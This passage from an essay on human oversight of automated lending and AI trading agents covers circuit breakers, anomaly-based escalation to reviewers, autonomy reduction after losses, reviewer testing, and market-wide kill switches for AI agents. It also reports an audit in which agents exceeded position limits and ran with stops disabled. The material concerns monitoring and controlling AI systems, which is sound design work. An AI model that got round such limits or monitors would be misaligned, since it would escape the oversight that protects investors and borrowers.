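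In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined more than forty policies and argued that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies expect of them. The policies can then make a flawed algorithm look safe. Green proposed that an agency should have to show evidence that its form of human oversight works before it uses an algorithm. He was writing about governments, but the same requirement would make sense for a lender. A bank could show how often its loan officers catch planted errors, including kinds of errors that were not in the model's training data.

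By this standard, the trading rules are better than a rule that only requires human approval. RTS 6 requires automatic limits that apply before a human overseer steps in, and it requires that she have independent colleagues and relevant skills. But firms can comply with all of it without learning whether anyone would notice a change in the market.

Despite this criticism, a human overseer can be worth having even if she doesn't make decisions more accurate, because someone then has to answer for them. A chief executive who must sign a yearly certificate has a reason to ask whether the controls work, and investigators know whom to question after a failure. Crootof and colleagues themselves include accountability and respect for the dignity of the people affected among the purposes a human in the loop can serve.

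This argument is more convincing for senior managers than for the person at the screen. A manager who sets the limits and the staffing has months to get them right. A reviewer with three seconds per alert has almost no control over the outcome, so blaming her for a miss would be unfair and would distract from whoever gave her so many alerts. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in the reviewer's position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

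EU data protection law generally bars lenders from leaving important decisions entirely to software. Where it allows exceptions, applicants can ask for a person to intervene, explain their side and contest the result. Adding a token human reviewer doesn't necessarily exempt the lender from these rules. In a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

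Appeals can also bring in new information after conditions change. If the model declines a haulier because fuel prices have doubled, he can show that his customers have agreed to pay the difference. But only people who were turned down have a reason to appeal. Suppose that after a shift a lender approves 60 applicants who will default and declines 20 who would have repaid. If half of those 20 appeal and win, the lender corrects 10 of its 80 mistakes, and the 60 bad loans draw no complaints until the borrowers stop paying.

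## Which forms of oversight hold up better in new conditions?

A firm that complies with all these rules must still decide which problems to leave to automatic limits and which to people. The main designs differ in how much they depend on someone understanding the problem. A loss limit works even if nobody knows the cause of the loss, while a reviewer can help only if the right cases reach her and she can judge them.

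| Design | What it catches | How fast it acts | How it fails | Evidence in new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic limits and halts | Large orders, losses or price movements, whatever the cause | Under a second to a few seconds | The threshold suits older conditions, or traders rush to sell before a halt | Market halts in 2016 and 2020, and one company's audit of its own agents |
| Selective escalation | Cases unlike the training data | Seconds to flag a case, hours or days to decide it | Cases look normal but their outcomes have changed, or too many reach the reviewer | Simulations and laboratory experiments |
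| Reduced autonomy after losses | Failures that have already cost money | Days to years | A healthy system has bad luck, or nobody is available to take over | One personal trading agent, whose trigger never went off |
| Prepared people | Changes that need context or judgement | Minutes to weeks | Skills fade, or the drills cover only familiar problems | Interviews and fieldwork |
| Market-wide kill switch for AI agents | Agents at many firms going wrong together | Seconds, once someone decides to use it | It removes buyers as well as sellers, or blocks payments | None |

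### Halting a whole market

In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops all share trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. Regulators approved these thresholds after the crash of May 2010, which was too small to trigger the older ones.

The index hit the first threshold four times in March 2020, as investors took in the scale of the pandemic, but never reached the second. On 9, 12 and 16 March, trading halted within about six minutes of the opening, and the index closed 7.6%, 9.5% and 12.0% lower. On 18 March, the halt came in the early afternoon, and the index recovered slightly to close 5.2% lower.

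Investors had good reasons to sell, so the further falls don't show that the halts failed. A halt gives people time to check their data, find cash and send in orders, but it can't undo bad news. A working group that the exchanges organised concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. The exchanges run the halts, so the group's conclusion was not independent, and nobody can observe how the same four days would have gone without the halts.

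China's experience was much worse. On 4 January 2016, its exchanges began halting trading for 15 minutes when an index of 300 large shares rose or fell 5%, and closing for the rest of the day after a 7% move. The index hit both thresholds on the first day. On 7 January it hit both again, and the market closed after about a quarter of an hour of trading. The regulator suspended the system that evening.

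A likely reason is that traders sold early because they feared the market would close before they could. Economists call this the magnet effect. A fund that must repay its clients the next morning can't risk a closure, so it sells while it can. Its sales bring the index closer to the threshold, which gives the next fund more reason to sell.

The distance between the thresholds affects how strong this incentive is. If prices follow a random walk without a trend, the chance of falling a further distance d before the close is:

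P(reach threshold) = 2 × [1 − Φ(d/σ)]

Here σ is the volatility expected for the rest of the day, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. After the first Chinese halt, the index was 2 percentage points from a full closure. With σ = 3%, the chance of reaching it was about 50%. After the first American halt, the index is 6 points from the second halt and 13 points from a closure. The same formula gives a chance of about 5% for the second halt and less than 1 in 50,000 for the closure. Real crashes are more extreme than a normal distribution predicts, but an American fund still has far less reason to hurry.

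China's regulator blamed the magnet effect when it suspended the system. But the currency was also weakening that week, and a ban on share sales by large investors was about to expire, so the thresholds were not the only reason to sell. The market had also moved 5% on several days in 2015, so a 5% threshold was close to ordinary trading. CME's pause in May 2010 lasted only five seconds, so traders had no reason to fear missing a whole day's trading.

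### Limits on a trading agent

The most detailed evidence on limits inside AI trading systems comes from Hygentra AI, a company developing such systems for private investors. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) audited four agents that their company ran from February to August 2026, mostly in cryptocurrencies. People wrote the rules, and within them an AI model chose each trade's asset, direction, profit target and stop, the price at which separate software closes a losing position.

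The audit covers 2,627 trades. About 82% were simulated at live market prices, and the rest were real orders. Of the total amount lost, 97.5% fell within the stops. For example, if a position had a stop at a 1% loss but lost 1.2%, only the extra 0.2 percentage points counted as outside the stop. None of the agents set wider stops after losing, as a frustrated human trader might.

During the audit, Bitcoin fell by 29% and then recovered, but volatility was high on only 34 of 208 days, so the agents spent little time in the conditions that matter most here. Simulated orders also don't move prices or run out of buyers. Real orders can do both in a crash, which makes stops less reliable.

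The controls failed twice. One agent was limited to five open positions but held six or seven for 28 days. Then, during a move to new infrastructure from 13 to 25 August, a configuration setting switched off the stops and profit targets. The setting had nothing to do with the market, but it left the agents unprotected just as prices began to move sharply, with Bitcoin rising by more than 7% on two days in that period. AllPath's stop-loss rules had also been inactive without its operator's knowledge. A firm could guard against this by regularly sending a test order that its limits should block.

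A strategy can also be wrong for the market even when its stops work. The busiest agent kept 95.7% of its losses within its stops and still lost an average of 0.043% per trade. Even if every stop had worked perfectly, it would have lost an average of 0.023%. All four agents lost money on average when prices drifted upwards with little volatility, which was the most common condition in the audit. A firm therefore needs a limit on its total losses as well as stops.

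### Sending only unusual cases to a person

Limits suit harms that software can measure, such as the size of a loss. A loan application from someone with an unfamiliar kind of income may need a person's judgement, but a lender can't afford to have someone read every application. In selective escalation, software scores how unusual each case is and sends only the most unusual ones to a person.

One common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how the inputs usually vary together. With two inputs, its square is:

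D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²)/(1 − ρ²)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the inputs' distances from their averages, in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose the inputs are income and spending, with a correlation of 0.8. An applicant who is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both gets a score of 2.5. An applicant whose income is 1.5 standard deviations below average and whose spending is 1.5 above gets 22.5, because that combination is rare even though neither figure is unusual alone.

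The lender then sets the threshold according to how many cases its staff can review:

1. It receives 1,000 applications a day, and its one reviewer needs 24 minutes for each case, so she can read 20 in an eight-hour day.
2. It therefore wants to send her the most unusual 2%. If the two inputs are normally distributed, the share of scores above a threshold t is e^(−t/2), which gives t ≈ 7.8.
3. The model decides every application with a score below 7.8, and the reviewer decides the rest.

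The first applicant's file stays with the model, while the second's goes to the reviewer, who can ask whether that applicant is living on savings or has just lost a job.

If a recession makes the inputs 50% more variable, the share of cases above the threshold rises from 2% to 17.6%, and the reviewer gets 176 cases a day. After a working week, 780 files are waiting, which is 39 days of work. If the lender lets the model decide the overflow, most of the unusual cases get no human review when they are most common. If the lender makes everyone wait, creditworthy applicants will go elsewhere.

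But the length of the queue is also a good warning that something has changed. On ordinary days the number of flagged cases would vary by only about four or five around its average of 20, so 176 would be unmistakable. A manager who saw that number could lower the maximum loan for everyone while staff found out what had changed, which would be more useful than asking the reviewer to read nine times as fast.

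The detector misses any change in P(y | x). When energy bills double in the earlier lending example, the reviewer still gets about 20 cases a day and may take that as a sign that nothing is wrong. The lender could reserve a few of those cases for randomly chosen applications, so that she also sees ordinary borrowers and might hear about their bills. It could also track missed first payments, which happen long before most defaults.

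### Watching all the decisions together

A detector that scores one case at a time can also miss a pattern across many cases, as De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026) show in a simulation in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*. They work at the Spanish bank Santander's AI laboratory but don't claim that the bank uses their proposals.

In the simulation, 200 lending systems assessed two groups of equally creditworthy applicants. One group had short credit histories, which made its scores less certain, and the systems marked applicants down for uncertainty. Each system passed its own fairness check because it treated applicants with the same score equally. But as the systems became more cautious in response to losses, the gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points.

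When software monitored the overall gap and reduced the authority of the systems responsible, the gap stayed at about 5 points. The simulated monitor could measure the gap perfectly and without delay, which a real bank could not do. The simulation also didn't account for the drawbacks of restricting the systems.

A second simulation tested a monitor that compared the current mix of decisions with the expected mix. It typically warned 65 time steps before a visible violation, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted only forbidden actions. However, the simulation's designers made harmless decisions change first, which favored the monitor that tracked the mix. That monitor would not detect a bank approving bad applicants and rejecting an equal number of good ones, because the mix of approvals and rejections would stay the same.

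In *Admissibility Alignment*, Duffey (2026) proposes judging the action instead of the inputs. Before a system acts, software simulates many possible futures. It blocks the action or refers it to a person if the action breaks a rule in too many of those futures, or if the average loss in the worst ones is too large. This could stop a dangerous trade even when the market looks familiar.

It would still depend on which scenarios the software simulated. If a fund in 2021 had simulated only scenarios in which bonds cushioned falls in shares, it would have seen little danger in owning both. Duffey also acknowledges that somebody has to make a value judgement about how many false alarms to accept to avoid a rare disaster.

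### Taking autonomy away after losses

An alternative that doesn't require anyone to define "unusual" is to let a system run by itself until it has lost a set amount, then require a person to approve its trades. The choice of that amount involves the same trade-off as any alarm. Consider a strategy with an average return of μ a year and a volatility of σ, whose owner requires approval after a fall of D from its highest value. If returns follow a random walk with a steady trend, the average time until the trigger goes off is:

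(σ²/2μ²)(e^a − a − 1), where a = 2μD/σ²

If the strategy stops working and μ drops to zero, the average time becomes D²/σ². The table shows the results for a strategy with a 10% annual return and 10% annual volatility, starting from its peak.

| Fall that triggers approval | Strategy still works | Strategy has stopped working | Stopped working and volatility has tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 months | 3 months | 7 trading days |
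| 10% | 2.2 years | 1 year | 28 trading days |
| 20% | 25 years | 4 years | 5 months |

A trigger set at a 5% loss hardly distinguishes a broken strategy from bad luck. A 20% trigger distinguishes them much better, but only after the owner has lost a fifth of the money. Both respond much sooner if volatility also rises, so they are better suited to turbulent markets than to a strategy that gradually stops working without a rise in volatility.

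The audit of Hygentra's agents could not test such a trigger because the records lack the size of about 89% of the positions. Without those sizes, nobody can calculate how far a whole account would have fallen. AllPath had a trigger of this kind, but its losses were never large enough to set it off.

Even when a trigger is well chosen, the person who has to take over may be asleep, busy or out of practice. It would be safer for the software to keep its stop-loss orders and continue closing positions, and to wait for approval only on trades that add risk. If nobody answered, the account's risk would gradually fall, instead of its positions being left unattended in a falling market. However, many firms with the same trigger could still sell at the same time.

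De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues suggest five levels of autonomy, from human review of every output to review only afterwards. A rule violation or a change in the overall pattern of decisions can lower a system's level at once, before it has lost money. Raising the level takes evidence and a person's approval. These requirements make sense in new conditions because a good week after a crash doesn't show that a model is suited to the new market.

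### People who have practised

In *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (2022), the sociologists Min and Borch studied how trading firms deal with such risks, using 189 interviews with market participants and fieldwork at an algorithmic trading firm. They describe automated markets as tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in, and complex, meaning that parts affect each other in ways nobody planned. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued that accidents should be expected in systems with both features, such as nuclear power plants.

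Min and Borch recommend that trading firms adopt habits from high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work with few accidents. These organisations treat small errors as warnings of larger ones. Knight could have started by treating the 97 e-mails sent before the market opened this way. In an emergency, these organisations also let the person who knows most decide, regardless of rank. But Min and Borch found that such caution can make the market less stable if many firms stop trading at the same time, as happened in May 2010.

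Staff can use their authority to stop a system more easily if they know in advance how sure they must be that it is faulty. Suppose disconnecting a system for a minute costs $200,000 in lost business, while a faulty system loses $10 million a minute, as Knight's did. Disconnecting it is then worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 2%. Without that threshold, a nervous trader might wait until she was 80% sure, which would usually be far too late.

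Members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium suggested more use of wargaming, in which people play through a simulated crisis. According to the minutes of their June 2026 meeting, such exercises could show how systems respond to unfamiliar data. For example, a firm could replay old prices to its traders and reverse the correlation between shares and bonds at an unannounced point. By recording when the traders noticed, what they chose and how long they took to act, the firm could estimate the three probabilities that determine how likely a useful intervention is.

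One of the consortium's working groups also proposed four steps for dealing with a failing AI system: identify the type of failure, look for observable signs of it, gather the minimum evidence needed for a diagnosis, and apply controls chosen in advance. That order is reasonable for a credit model, but for a fast trading system like Knight's, containing the damage should usually come first.

Firms also need to know whether their overseers can still do the job. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose testing people before automation begins, giving them regular exercises on realistic cases, and requiring a minimum amount of practice and periodic recertification. They argue that a credit analyst who hasn't assessed a loan herself for years can't meaningfully review a system that assesses loans. They haven't tested whether their programme would prevent this loss of skill.

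Tests that plant errors for a reviewer to catch need enough errors to tell a good reviewer from a poor one. With 20 planted errors and a pass mark of 14, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors on average has a 91% chance of passing, and one who catches half has a 6% chance. With five errors and a pass mark of four, the chances are 74% and 19%. Some of the errors should be of kinds the reviewer hasn't seen before, or the test will measure only how well the reviewer remembers the previous test.

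Planting errors among real cases could also keep reviewers alert, since they would no longer go months without finding anything. Airport security services similarly add images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. To keep loan officers' skills from fading, a lender could have each officer decide some applications every week without seeing the model's score. This would take time, and some decisions would probably be worse than the model's, but the lender would still have people who could take over if the model failed.

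### Stopping AI agents across the market

Even well-prepared staff can't see what agents at other firms are about to do, which is the main argument for a control that covers the whole market. Breeden suggested exploring such a control in a June 2026 speech, and also raised the possibility of building public policy goals into the agents' objectives. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* (2026) described her speech as a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough.

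Circuit breakers already stop AI agents along with everyone else, so a separate kill switch for them would be useful mainly if it could stop only the faulty ones. Brokers and exchanges would then have to know which orders came from AI agents, and ideally which language model each agent used. If regulators stopped every agent, they might also remove buyers that would have cushioned a fall in prices.

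At the AI Consortium's February 2026 meeting, some members raised a different objection, that a kill switch for one system could also impede payments across the financial system, according to the Bank of England's minutes. For example, a bank might use one AI service both to plan trades and to screen outgoing payments for fraud. If an authority ordered the bank to switch off the service, the trades would stop, but payments might pile up too. Some of them could be margin payments, the extra deposits that brokers demand after losses. If a client's payment doesn't arrive, the client may appear to have defaulted, and its broker may then sell its holdings, adding to the fall in prices that the kill switch was meant to stop.

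The objection is strongest against a switch that turns off a whole system. Withdrawing only an agent's permission to open new positions would not affect payments, and could still let the agent cancel orders and reduce its risk. Banks would have to separate those permissions beforehand, which may be difficult where several services share one model. This problem could become more common, since Business Quarter reports that autonomous AI use is expanding across payments, trading and investment services.

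In February, members also discussed whether AI agents might act too fast for kill switches and circuit breakers as firms now operate them. Some asked whether agents posed any risk that older trading algorithms did not. Others pointed to the agents' scale and unpredictability, since the same input can lead an AI system to different actions. One working group thought that firms might need circuit breakers with preset thresholds for the riskiest uses, so that they would not have to wait for an official to decide.

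By June, a group studying how trouble spreads had separated fast failures from slow ones. An outage at an AI supplier could affect many firms within minutes, while shared errors could build up gradually across firms and be visible only to someone who compared them. A kill switch might help with a fast failure, but for a slow one regulators would first need data from many firms and would then have time to discuss what to do.

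### Is live intervention an illusion?

According to *Illusion of Control*, a workshop paper from the 2025 NeurIPS AI conference, human oversight of AI-driven markets is fragile and often illusory because people can't match the speed of the systems they oversee. Its examples are Knight Capital and the May 2010 crash. Instead of live intervention, it recommends circuit breakers that adjust to conditions, restrictions placed on models before they run, and agents that monitor themselves and refer only ambiguous cases to people.

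The argument is convincing for fast trading. With a loss limit of $500,000, a system losing money as fast as Knight's would reach the limit in three seconds, too soon for anyone to do anything useful. A system losing $1,000 a minute would take more than eight hours, which is long enough to investigate, ask a colleague and choose a response. The two examples are well-known failures, so they can't show how often people stop a problem before it becomes a failure. At Citigroup, hard blocks cancelled more than half of the basket's value, but the trader ended the selling.

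Self-monitoring is the weakest part of the proposal, because an agent that is confident but wrong will not refer the case to a person. A separate detector, a random sample of cases and a fixed loss limit would each offer some protection, because they don't rely on the agent's self-assessment.

Automatic safeguards also need people to set and revise them. China's regulator withdrew its circuit breaker after four days of trading. People had to make that decision because the system's thresholds could only halt trading. Banks also relied on human judgement in 2020 when they added overlays, or manual adjustments, to their loan-loss models. Decisions like these take days or weeks, so they don't need to be automated for speed.

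More time doesn't guarantee a good decision, though, as Zillow's add-ons and Citigroup's unreviewed price threshold showed. A firm can make such mistakes less likely by giving every emergency change an expiry date. If Citigroup had raised its threshold in March 2020 for only 30 days at a time, someone would have had to renew it about 25 times before the mistyped order of May 2022.
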